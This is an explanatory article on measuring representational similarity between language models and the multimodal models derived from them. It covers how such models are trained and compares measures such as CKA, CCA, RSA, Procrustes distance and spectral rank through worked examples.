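# Similarity of internal representations between models derived from a common base

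## Models built from a shared base, and what is compared

Representational similarity is the degree to which two neural networks encode the same inputs in the same way. Researchers measure it between many kinds of networks, including ones that share only their task. In some cases, one network was built from the other, or both were built from the same model. For example, a developer trains a language model on text, and then that developer or someone else trains it further, often so that it can take in images or sound, or control a robot. The base model is the one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) serve as the starting point. A derived model is any model that results from further training or editing of those weights.

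Researchers have built expensive tools for inspecting and controlling text-only models, and these tools work on a derived model only if it still encodes information as its base did. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) relied on this shared encoding when they used directions found in text-only models to adjust how image-reading models derived from them answered questions about pictures.

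### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, or words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up a vector for each input token in an embedding table, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry. A stack of layers, around thirty in a model with seven billion parameters, then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention step, in which the vector at one position takes in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector, so every layer reads from and writes to the same *d*-dimensional space, where *d* is usually a few thousand.

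A token's hidden state is the vector that represents it after a given layer. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score for each possible next token. In most language models, tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so only the last token has access to the whole input.

### From language model to vision-language model

A vision-language model usually has three parts. The vision encoder is a separate network, often one trained to match images with captions, that turns an image into a grid of vectors. The connector is a trained module that maps those vectors into the language model's input space. The language model, initialised from the base model, is the backbone. The mapped vectors occupy a run of positions in the input sequence alongside the text tokens, and the backbone's layers process both with the same weights.

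LLaVA-1.5 is the plainest example among the models that Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, examined. Its connector is a network of two layers, and its backbone is Vicuna, a language model already tuned for conversation. Its developers trained it in two stages:

- In stage 1 they trained only the connector, on 558,000 image–text pairs.
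- In stage 2 they trained the connector and the backbone together on 665,000 instruction examples, and left the vision encoder as it was.

The connector is trained first because it starts with random weights, and a backbone trained on its early output would adapt to noise. *nnFoundation* (2026), a project on three-dimensional medical scans, uses this order to keep the language model's features from collapsing. In stage 1, the error signal passes backwards through the frozen backbone to reach the connector, but the backbone's weights don't change.

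Larger systems follow the same plan with more data. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then unfroze everything and trained on roughly 2.1 trillion more. Qwen3-VL places visual tokens in the input, but it also adds visual features from inside the encoder directly to the hidden states of the first three backbone layers, which affects layer-by-layer comparison. Llama-3.2-Vision departs further from the simple design by feeding image features into extra cross-attention layers, one after every fourth ordinary layer, instead of placing visual tokens in the sequence.

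### How far the weights can move

Derived models differ in how much training can change the backbone. At one extreme, the backbone is frozen. Palacios and colleagues note that Meta never updated the language weights when training Llama-3.2-Vision. Its hidden states should therefore exactly match those of the underlying language model when the input has no image, because the cross-attention layers then have no image features to process. A perfect similarity score in such a case only reflects how the model was built.

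Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) allows a restricted change. For a weight matrix *W*, the method keeps *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with

*W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

where *r* is the rank, the inner dimension shared by *B* and *A*, and α sets the strength. *Read Before You Use* (2026) applied LoRA to the backbone of Qwen3-VL with a rank of 16 and an α of 32. For a square matrix of 4,096 rows, rank 16 means about 131,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million, and the added term can shift the matrix's output along at most 16 directions. That limit holds for each matrix separately. A backbone contains hundreds of them, with nonlinear steps in between, so the hidden states of a late layer can still move in many more than 16 directions.

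Full fine-tuning lets every backbone weight change, typically on a fairly small set of instruction examples, as in the second stage of LLaVA-1.5. Continued pretraining also lets every weight change, but it uses far more data of a more general kind. The difference between the two is a matter of degree. Developers who continue pretraining generally mix in plain text to protect the model's language ability. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), for example, kept 70 per cent text in the mixture. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* that text performance collapsed when the continued training used only image captions.

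Three published pairs of models show the range. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected the figures below for *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, which compares language models and the vision-language models derived from them with brain scans and eye movements of people reading.

| Base model | Derived model | Layers in each | Training of the base | Further training | What could change in the backbone |
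|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | about 7 trillion text tokens | about 1.4 trillion text and image tokens | all weights |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | DeepSeek-VL-7B | 30 | about 2 trillion text tokens | about 400 billion tokens | all weights |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Idefics2-8B | 32 | undisclosed | about 1.5 billion images and 225 billion text tokens | LoRA terms only |

For Qwen2 and DeepSeek, the further training was substantial, using about a fifth as many tokens as the original training. Idefics2 also trained on a large amount of data. LoRA limits the form that weight changes can take, but its use is little indication of how long the training lasted.

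Native multimodal pretraining differs from all of these because images are present from the first training step. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, describe adding vision to a finished language model as the dominant approach and explore the alternative. They trained models from scratch on up to 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens, using a simple embedding layer for image patches and no pretrained vision encoder. The term "native" is not always used this strictly. The native runs of Liew and colleagues used a pretrained encoder, and only the language part was trained from scratch. In either case, a native model has no text-only base. Researchers can train a text-only model with the same recipe for comparison, but it is trained separately and the native model is not derived from it. This distinction is becoming more relevant,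 since Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Gestalt*, count the recent Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 among the native models.

### The representation matrix

To compare two models, a researcher runs both on the same *n* inputs and records one hidden state per input at a chosen layer. These vectors form the rows of a representation matrix with *n* rows and *d* columns. A similarity measure takes two such matrices and returns a score. Each row must represent the same input in both matrices, or two inputs that the researcher treats as equivalent. The columns need not correspond, and many measures work when the matrices have different numbers of columns.

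Several choices made in building the matrix can change the score, including the choice of inputs. Palacios and colleagues used up to 3,000 questions about images from each of five datasets, whereas the reading study by Wu and colleagues used 148 sentences from five science articles. A score describes how much the models agree on those inputs and may not hold for others. Some measures also give inflated values when the matrix has few rows and thousands of columns.

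Researchers also choose which token supplies the row. The last token has access to the whole input, so its hidden state can summarize that input, but the model also prepares its output there. Palacios and colleagues found that in multiple-choice prompts, the late layers group inputs more by the letter of the correct answer than by what the image shows. Two models might therefore have similar hidden states at the last token because they give the same answers. An average over all tokens depends less on the upcoming output, but it blurs differences between words, and a single token with unusually large values can dominate it. Averaging also helps when two models split words into different tokens. Wu and colleagues averaged the tokens within each word, which let them match words even between Qwen2 and Mistral, two unrelated models.

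A base model and its derived model normally have the same number of layers, so each layer can be compared with its counterpart, layer 10 with layer 10. Qwen2-7B has 28 layers and Mistral-7B has 32, so comparing them requires a rule for pairing layers, such as matching by relative depth or searching for the best match. A researcher who wants one number for a whole model must also summarise across layers. Wu and colleagues used the median, which is robust to outliers but hides a difference confined to a few layers.

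Yang and colleagues compared their model with its base using embeddings, the vectors before the first layer, rather than hidden states. Each embedding represents a vocabulary entry without any context. Two models can have almost identical embeddings and still diverge in later layers.

### Three comparisons

Studies of related models report similarity scores for three different pairings, and a high score means something different in each.

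**Base and derived model on the same text.** A base language model and a multimodal model built on it form a matched pair when run on identical inputs. The inputs have to be text because the base model cannot process images. Wu and colleagues ran their vision-language models with no image or image placeholder, and they chose checkpoints without instruction tuning so that the effects of conversational training would not be mixed with those of visual training. Any difference in the hidden states then reflects how the weights were trained, but not necessarily the training on images. Wu and colleagues warn that the derived models had also trained on large amounts of additional text, with new data mixtures and optimisation settings, and that these influences cannot be separated using released checkpoints.

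The comparison also depends on finding the right base. Meta trained the vision pathway of Llama-3.2-Vision against one version of the Llama-3.1 backbone and later swapped in the instruction-tuned version. Anyone who compared the finished model with the earlier backbone would measure the effect of instruction tuning on text and might mistake it for an effect of vision.

**Image and caption inside one derived model.** In this comparison, a single set of weights produces both matrices. Palacios and colleagues paired each question about an image with a second prompt in which a caption replaced the image, and recorded the hidden state of the final token in each. People had written the captions for two of the datasets, and the researchers used Qwen3-VL to generate captions for the others. If a caption omits a detail, the two hidden states will differ for reasons unrelated to the model. The comparison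 also doesn't measure whether the model has stayed close to its base, because image and text representations could drift away from the base together and still match each other closely. To find out what tuning contributed, Palacios and colleagues repeated the measurement on checkpoints from before and after instruction tuning.

Two models derived from the same base, called siblings here, can be compared with each other or, one at a time, with their common parent. Yang and colleagues compared five multimodal models with their parent, LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model initialised from Qwen3-8B, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL also has a Qwen3 backbone, so these two are candidates for a direct comparison. They are siblings only if both started from the same checkpoint, which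 the shared Qwen3 name doesn't establish because Qwen released Qwen3-8B in a pretrained and a post-trained version. High similarity between siblings is also weak evidence that their separate training changed them in similar ways, because two models that have changed little from their parent will resemble each other anyway.

### Why a common starting point matters for measurement

A hidden state is a list of *d* numbers, and each number is a position along one axis of the model's internal space. Those axes are largely arbitrary. Suppose that someone rotates the whole space of a trained transformer, so that every hidden state *x* becomes *xQ*, where *Q* is a rotation matrix, and multiplies every weight matrix *W* that reads hidden states by the reverse rotation *Q*ᵀ. The product is unchanged:

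(*xQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*) = *xW*

The rotated model gives exactly the same outputs as the original if the matrices that write to the hidden states are adjusted to match and the scale factors of the normalisation steps are folded into the neighbouring matrices. The task therefore does not determine the axes, and there is no reason to expect two models that began from different random weights to share them. Subtracting one model's hidden state from the other's, or taking the cosine of the angle between them, gives no meaningful result.

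The rotation does preserve relations between inputs. If *X* is a representation matrix, *XX*ᵀ is the table of inner products between its rows, and the rotated model has the same table because (*XQ*)(*XQ*)ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ. Geometric similarity is agreement in how inputs lie relative to one another, regardless of the axes. Standard measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) capture it and apply to any two models. Coordinate alignment is the stricter condition that the same directions encode the same information, so that a classifier fitted on one model's hidden states works on the other's.

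Before the first update to its backbone, a derived model has the same hidden states on text as its base, in the same coordinates. Later updates may shift these states, but the training objective does not reward rotating the whole space. It therefore makes sense to compare hidden states directly between models that share a base, and Yang and colleagues could report distances and cosines alongside CKA. If a derived model had rotated its space, it would score high on CKA but low on cosine.

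How well training preserves the axes has to be tested in each case. Gan and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2-9B and PaliGemma2-10B, a descendant that also takes images as input. They added a direction associated with the word "red" in the text-only model, without conversion, to the descendant's hidden states for image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the strength, the descendant's description of a yellow-orange image shifted to orange and then to red.

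Because the models share common axes, a researcher can also compare how two derived models changed from their base. If *h*₀ is the base's hidden state on some text, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the derived models' hidden states on the same text, the researcher can compare *h*₁ − *h*₀ with *h*₂ − *h*₀ instead of comparing *h*₁ with *h*₂. Subtracting *h*₀ removes what both models retain from the base, which would otherwise dominate the similarity score when the changes are small.

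## Measures of geometric similarity and what each one ignores

A rotated copy of a transformer gives the same outputs as the original, so a researcher may want a similarity measure that scores the two as identical. Other changes are harder to judge. If one model's hidden states spread three times as far along some direction as another's, both models may encode the same facts but give them different prominence. Similarity measures score such cases differently because they have different invariances, which are the changes to a representation matrix that don't affect the score.

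*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) defines a family of measures that differ in which transformations they ignore. The researcher chooses a set of allowed transformations, and two matrices *X* and *Y* are equivalent if *X* = *YT* for some *T* in the set. A narrow set contains only reorderings of the columns, a wider one contains all rotations and reflections, and a still wider one contains every invertible linear map, including those that stretch and shear the space. As the set grows, more pairs of models count as identical.

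### Four points and two altered copies

Suppose four inputs have two-dimensional hidden states, which form the rows of *X*. Rotating every row of *X* by 90 degrees gives *R*, and multiplying the first column of *X* by 3 gives *S*.

| Input | *X* | Rotated copy *R* | Stretched copy *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−3, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
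| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

Many measures first centre the matrices by subtracting each column's mean, so that the position of the whole cloud of points has no effect. Each column here already has a mean of zero. In the formulas below, ‖*M*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *M*.

### Cosine and direct distance

The simplest comparison takes each input's vector *x* in one model and its vector *y* in the other and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

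cos(*x*, *y*) = *x*·*y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

For input 1, the dot product of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0, and the other three inputs also give 0, so the mean cosine between *X* and *R* is 0. Every row of *S* points the same way as the matching row of *X*, so their mean cosine is 1. Cosine ignores vector length, so it doesn't show that inputs 1 and 2 have moved outwards in *S*.

Mean cosine similarity is sensitive to a shared offset. Adding 10 to every entry of both *X* and *R* raises the mean cosine between them from 0 to above 0.99, because the offset then accounts for nearly all of each vector's length. Hidden states with a large common component therefore need centring before a high cosine is informative.

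The direct distance ‖*X* − *Y*‖ ignores nothing. Each row of *R* is √2 away from its counterpart in *X*, so the total distance is √(2 + 2 + 2 + 2) = √8, or about 2.83. In *S*, two rows have moved by 2 and the other two haven't moved, so the distance is √(4 + 4), also about 2.83. The two copies are equally far from the original, although only one has kept its geometry.

### Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance is what remains of the direct distance after the best possible rotation:

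*P*(*X*, *Y*) = min ‖*X* − *YQ*‖ over all rotations and reflections *Q*

where *X* and *Y* are centred. It comes from the statistical study of shape, in which Kendall defined a shape as what is left of a set of landmark points when rotation, position and overall size don't count. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, treat the inputs as the landmarks. They also give a closed form, based on a result by Schönemann, that makes a search over rotations unnecessary:

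*P*² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of *X*ᵀ*Y*)

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. For *X* and *R*, both singular values of *X*ᵀ*R* are 2, so *P*² = 4 + 4 − 2 × (2 + 2) = 0. Turning *R* back by 90 degrees restores *X* exactly. For *X* and *S*, the singular values are 6 and 2, so *P*² = 4 + 20 − 2 × (6 + 2) = 8. The distance is still 2.83 because no rotation brings *S* closer to *X*.

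Doubling every entry in both matrices increases the Procrustes distance. To ignore overall size, a researcher can divide each matrix by its norm first, or report the sum of the singular values divided by ‖*X*‖ ‖*Y*‖. That ratio is 1 for the rotated copy and 8/√80, or 0.89, for the stretched one.

This distance also obeys the triangle inequality, which is useful for comparing models derived from a common base. If two such models lie at Procrustes distances of 2 and 3 from their base, they can't be more than 5 apart. Williams and colleagues point out that the usual scores based on CCA, RSA and CKA, all explained below, don't necessarily obey this inequality.

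### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores any invertible linear map applied to either representation. Hotelling introduced it in 1936, and Raghu and colleagues used it to compare neural networks in 2017. CCA finds one direction in each representation such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no dimensions remain. The usual score is the mean of these correlations.

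An equivalent calculation first whitens each matrix, which makes its columns uncorrelated and gives them equal variance:

*X*w = *X*(*X*ᵀ*X*)^(−1/2)

The canonical correlations are the singular values of *X*wᵀ*Y*w. In the example, *X*ᵀ*X* is diagonal with entries 2 and 2, so whitening divides *X* by √2. *S*ᵀ*S* is diagonal with entries 18 and 2, so whitening divides the first column of *S* by √18, which turns 3 into 1/√2, and the second by √2. The result equals *X*w, so both canonical correlations between *X* and *S* are 1, even though *S* is a stretched copy of *X*. The rotated copy also scores 1, because a rotation is an invertible linear map.

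*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) argues that measures that ignore all invertible linear maps discard too much information. It proves that when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, such a measure can't distinguish between full-rank representations. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so this result applies to a study with a few hundred inputs.

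They also argue that scale carries information. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different random weights tend to agree on their high-variance directions. CCA gives the same score whether two networks agree only on those directions or only on the lowest-variance ones.

### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. They credit the index itself to earlier work on kernel methods by Cristianini and colleagues (2002) and Cortes and colleagues (2012). For centred matrices, its linear form is

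CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

CKA can also be computed from the tables of inner products between inputs, *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding the products gives the numerator. CKA is thus the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is written as one long list of numbers.

In the example, *XX*ᵀ has eight non-zero entries. Each input has an inner product of 1 with itself, and the opposite pairs, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, have −1. Rotation leaves this table unchanged, so the CKA of *X* and *R* is 8/(√8 × √8) = 1. In the table for *S*, the four entries that involve inputs 1 and 2 become 9 or −9, and the other four stay at 1 or −1. The calculation is then:

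- The numerator is 4 × 9 + 4 × 1 = 40.
- The length of the table for *X* is √8.
- The length of the table for *S* is √(4 × 81 + 4 × 1) = √328.
- CKA is 40/(√8 × √328) = 40/51.2, or about 0.78.

Linear CKA ignores rotations, reflections, offsets and uniform scaling, but it changes when a single direction is stretched, because it gives more weight to directions with more variance. The normalised Procrustes score ignores the same changes as linear CKA, but its value for *S*, 0.89, is different. Harvey and colleagues found only a loose relationship between the two measures and advise against treating them as interchangeable.

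Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional image classifiers with the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. It was the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time with linear CKA, 45.4 per cent with linear regression and 1.4 per cent with mean CCA. On the encoder layers of translation transformers, however, all the measures did better than chance, and a version of CCA was among the slightly better ones. The experiment is therefore weak grounds for ruling out CCA in studies of language models.

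The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, note that common measures, including CCA and CKA, often disagree on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare brains that have no matching neurons. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini described it in 2008. For each model, the researcher computes the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs, then correlates the two models' lists of distances. The correlation is traditionally Spearman's, which uses only the rank order of the distances, but some studies use Pearson's, which uses their values.

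Four inputs form six pairs:

| Pair | Distance in *X* | Distance in *S* | Rank in *X* | Rank in *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 1 |
| each of the other four | √2 | √10 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Tied distances share the average of their ranks. The mean rank is 3.5. The first two pairs each deviate from it by +2 in *X*, and by +2.5 and −2.5 in *S*, so the products of their deviations are 5 and −5. The other four pairs contribute nothing because their deviation in *S* is 0. The products sum to 0, so Spearman's correlation is 0. Pearson's correlation on the same distances is 0.32. The rotated copy has the same distances as *X*, so both of its correlations with *X* are 1.

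The stretch therefore lowers rank-based RSA to 0, whereas it lowered CKA to 0.78 and left CCA unchanged. With only six pairs, one reversal has an outsized effect, and here inputs 3 and 4 went from being among the farthest apart in *X* to being the closest together in *S*. Still, the example shows that two models can hold exactly the same information and have a low RSA score.

RSA ignores rotations, reflections, offsets and uniform scaling. With Spearman's correlation, it also ignores any change that keeps the distances in the same order. The measures agree more closely on perfect matches than on partial ones. As Harvey and colleagues note, two representations have identical distance tables exactly when the Procrustes distance between them is zero.

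### Same geometry, different coordinates

Suppose the first coordinate of *X* encodes whether a review is favourable, with input 1 favourable, input 2 unfavourable and the other two neutral. A linear readout fitted on *X* multiplies each row by the weights *w* = (1, 0) and correctly returns 1, −1, 0 and 0. On the rotated copy, the same readout returns 0, 0, −1 and 1, wrongly labelling the first two reviews neutral, the third unfavourable and the fourth favourable.

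The information is still in *R* along the second axis, so a readout with weights (0, 1) recovers all four labels. In general, if a readout *w* recovers the labels from *X*, then *Q*ᵀ*w* recovers them from *XQ*, for the same reason that a rotated transformer can keep its outputs.

Perfect geometric similarity thus guarantees that a suitable readout exists for the other model, but coordinate alignment requires the original *w* to work without refitting. *R* has a CKA of 1 with *X* but no coordinate alignment with it for this task. *S* has a lower CKA with *X* than *R* does, but the original readout transfers to it, returning 3, −3, 0 and 0, which have the correct signs and three times the original magnitude.

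Trained models can also have geometrically similar representations without a readout transferring well between them. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on pairs of artificial languages that shared their abstract grammar but not their vocabulary. In the middle layers, sentences and their translations had similar sets of neighbours. They then trained a linear readout to recover a shared grammatical variable in one language and applied it to the other without refitting. The readout transferred only when the transformers' training data included enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Without any mixed sentences, more training data increased geometric similarity but did not produce substantial transfer.

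Williams and colleagues motivate their measures by saying that the neurons of two networks have no direct correspondence. That may not hold for a base and a model derived from it, because the derived model started with the base's axes. If the derived model's representations differed from the base's only by a rotation, CKA, CCA, RSA and Procrustes distance would all give a perfect score, even if the base's readouts no longer worked on the derived model.

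To detect such a change, a researcher can compare the direct distance with the Procrustes distance. Rotation accounts for all of the difference for *R*, where the distance falls from 2.83 to 0, and none of it for *S*, where the distance stays at 2.83. On real hidden states, the best rotation *Q* has millions of adjustable values and can fit noise when there are few inputs, so a fair test requires fitting *Q* on one set of inputs and measuring the distance on another.

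### Global and local measures

The measures so far take in the whole arrangement of inputs, and the largest distances tend to dominate them. Neighbourhood overlap instead considers only the inputs closest to each point. If *N*ₓ(*i*) and *N*ᵧ(*i*) are the sets of the *k* nearest neighbours of input *i* in the two models, the score is

overlap = average over *i* of |*N*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵧ(*i*)| / *k*

Palacios and colleagues credit the mutual *k*-nearest neighbours measure to Doimo and colleagues (2020), and Huh and colleagues (2024) popularised it under that name. With Euclidean distance, it ignores rotations, offsets, uniform scaling and any other change that leaves each input with the same *k* neighbours.

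With *k* = 2, the nearest neighbours of inputs 1 and 2 in *X* are 3 and 4, and those of 3 and 4 are 1 and 2. The rotated copy has the same sets and scores 1. In *S*, inputs 1 and 2 keep their neighbours. Inputs 3 and 4 are now each other's closest neighbours, with 1 and 2 tied for second, so each keeps one of its original two. The overlap is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.75.

That is barely above chance. The expected overlap for unrelated representations is *k*/(*n* − 1), which here is 2/3. Doshi and colleagues used *k* = 10 and 2,048 sentence pairs, for which chance is about 0.005. A raw overlap is therefore hard to interpret without *k* and *n*. Ties also affect the overlap. With *k* = 1, breaking them independently at random gives *X* and *R* an expected overlap of only 0.5, although their geometry is identical. A fixed rule, such as taking the lower-numbered input, can instead produce agreement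 that isn't in the representations.

Global and local scores can differ sharply. Suppose 1,000 inputs fall into two distant groups of 500, and two models both separate the groups but arrange the inputs at random inside each one. The gap between groups dominates the inner products, so CKA is close to 1, but the nearest-neighbor overlap with *k* = 10 is only about 10/499, or 0.02. Two models would produce scores like these if both separated code from poetry but differed in which poems they placed close together.

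Global scores can fall even when almost every input keeps its closest neighbours, if the arrangement of inputs in one model is a bent version of the arrangement in the other. For example, when inputs lie along a straight line in one model and along a nearly closed circle in the other, the two ends of the line are far apart in the first model but close together in the second, which lowers the global scores.

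### Symmetric and directional measures

CKA, CCA, RSA, Procrustes distance and neighbourhood overlap give the same result whichever model comes first. They can't show that one model contains everything the other does and more. Suppose that a third copy *C* keeps only the first column of *X*. Linear CKA between them is 0.71 in either order. Linear regression separates the two directions. Its score is the share of variance in one representation that a linear map from the other can explain:

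*R*² = 1 − min ‖*Y* − *XB*‖² / ‖*Y*‖² over all matrices *B*

*X* predicts *C* with an *R*² of 1 because *C* is the first column of *X*. *C* predicts only that column, which holds half the variance of *X*, so the *R*² for predicting *X* from *C* is 0.5.

Information imbalance is a directional measure that uses neighbours in place of a linear map. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced it for datasets in general, with applications to Covid-19 policy and materials science. For each input, the researcher finds its nearest neighbour in *X* and looks up that neighbour's rank by distance in *Y*, where rank 1 is the closest. The score is the average rank, scaled by 2/*n*:

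Δ(*X* → *Y*) = (2/*n*) × average rank in *Y* of the nearest neighbour in *X*

A value near 0 means that closeness in *X* predicts closeness in *Y*, and a value near 1 means that it predicts nothing. Low values therefore indicate agreement, whereas high values do in CKA. The measure depends on ranks, so it ignores overall scale, as *Compressing local atomic neighbourhood descriptors* (2021) notes when contrasting it with a correlation over all pairs of distances.

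The four-point example is too small for this measure, since the lowest possible value is 2/*n*, or 0.5. Averaging over ties, the nearest neighbours in *X* have a mean rank of 1.5 in *R*, which gives 0.75 in both directions. For the stretched copy:

- From *X* to *S*, the average ranks for the four inputs are 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5, so Δ = (2/4) × 2 = 1.
- From *S* to *X*, they are 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 3, so Δ = (2/4) × 2.25 = 1.125.

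With thousands of inputs, the floor is close to 0 and the pair of values becomes informative. Glielmo and colleagues distinguish four cases. The representations are equivalent if both values are low and independent if both are near 1. If the values are intermediate and similar, each representation has information the other lacks. If one value is low and the other is high, one representation contains the other.

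They illustrated this with points from a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud that was ten times thinner along *z* than along *x* and *y*. Distances based on *x* and *y* were practically equivalent to distances based on all three coordinates, and the information in distances based on *x* alone was contained in the three-coordinate distances.

In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) compared the measures on data where they knew which of two variables was more informative about the other. They drew 2,500 ten-dimensional vectors *X*, applied a linear map that kept between one and ten dimensions, and added noise to obtain *Y*. CKA, RSA and neighbourhood overlap tracked how much structure the map had preserved. Only information imbalance also showed that *X* was more informative about *Y* than *Y* was about *X*. The comparison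 did not include regression, which is also directional but detects only linear relationships.

The direction of comparison matters for multimodal models because their backbones learned from text first. Palacios and colleagues used information imbalance to compare images with captions because they expected the text representations to contain more information than the image representations.

### Choosing a measure for a matched pair

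Each measure compares a different aspect of the representations that a base model and its derived model produce for the same text. The two right-hand columns show the results when *X* stands for the base model and each altered copy for a derived model.

| Question | Measure | Rotated copy | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do matching hidden states still point the same way? | Mean cosine, after centring | 0 | 1 |
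| How far have the hidden states moved? | Direct distance | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| How much of that movement is more than a rotation? | Procrustes distance | 0 | 2.83 |
| Do the models hold the same linearly readable information, at any strength? | CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Do the high-variance directions arrange the inputs in the same way? | Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| Are the same pairs of inputs relatively far apart? | RSA, Spearman | 1 | 0 |
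| Does each input keep its closest neighbours? | Neighbourhood overlap, *k* = 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Does one model predict the other's neighbours better than the reverse? | Information imbalance | 0.75 both ways | 1 from the base, 1.125 to the base |
| Will a readout fitted on the base work unchanged? | Readout accuracy on the derived model | Fails | Right signs, three times the strength |

Comparing a derived model with its base requires at least one measure that depends on the axes, such as centred cosine, and one that ignores them, such as CKA. If CKA is high and the cosine is low, training has probably rotated the space, and tools made for the base need refitting. If the cosine is high and CKA is low, the directions are preserved but their relative strengths have changed, so a steering vector may still work at a different strength. High values on both make transfer likely, but each is an average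 over inputs and directions. A readout that relies on one low-variance direction can fail while both scores stay near 1, so anyone who needs a particular tool to transfer has to test it on the derived model.

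## Spectral measures of similarity

CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, which is why stretching one column of *X* lowered its CKA with the original from 1 to 0.78. Spectral measures describe how variance is spread over directions. Most apply to one model at a time, so a researcher computes them for the base and the derived model and compares the results.

### The covariance spectrum

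For a centred representation matrix *X* with *n* rows and *d* columns, the covariance matrix is

Σ = *X*ᵀ*X* / *n*

An eigenvector of Σ is a direction *v* that the matrix only rescales, so that Σ*v* = λ*v*. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the inputs' positions along *v*. The covariance spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest, which add up to the total variance.

The eigenvalues for the four points in *X* are both 0.5. The rotated copy *R* has the same eigenvalues, because rotation changes the eigenvectors but not the eigenvalues. The stretched copy *S* has eigenvalues of 4.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 9 to 1.

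The spectrum also doesn't depend on which input produced which hidden state. Shuffling the rows of *X* doesn't change *X*ᵀ*X*, so a model that permuted its hidden states among the sentences would have the same spectrum. CKA, RSA and neighbourhood overlap normally fall when the rows of only one matrix are shuffled.

### Matrix entropy and effective rank

Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives the share of variance *p*ᵢ in each direction. Matrix entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread, and the effective rank is its exponential:

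entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

effective rank = exp(entropy)

The effective rank is *d* when *d* directions share the variance equally, so it is 1 when one direction has all the variance. For eigenvalues of 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 and the effective rank is about 1.38. Centred data from *n* inputs vary in at most *n* − 1 directions, so the effective rank for 148 sentences can't exceed 147, however many dimensions the model has.

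A second definition uses the singular values of *X* instead of the eigenvalues. These are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, here 3 and 1. The shares become 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy rises to 0.562, and the effective rank rises to about 1.75. Taking square roots evens out the shares, so the effective rank under this definition is never lower than under the first.

Both definitions are called RankMe. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) computes it from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) computes it from singular values and attributes the measure to Garrido and colleagues (2023). Anyone who compares a published value with a new one has to check which definition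 was used for the published value.

Stable rank is a simpler alternative, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. For 9 and 1 it is 10/9, or about 1.11.

### The decay exponent and the shape of the spectrum

In many networks, the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their position in the list:

λᵢ ∝ *i*^(−α)

The decay exponent α summarises the spectrum in one number. At α = 0 all directions have equal variance. At α = 1 the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and at α = 2 it has a hundredth. Researchers estimate α by plotting the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes and fitting a straight line.

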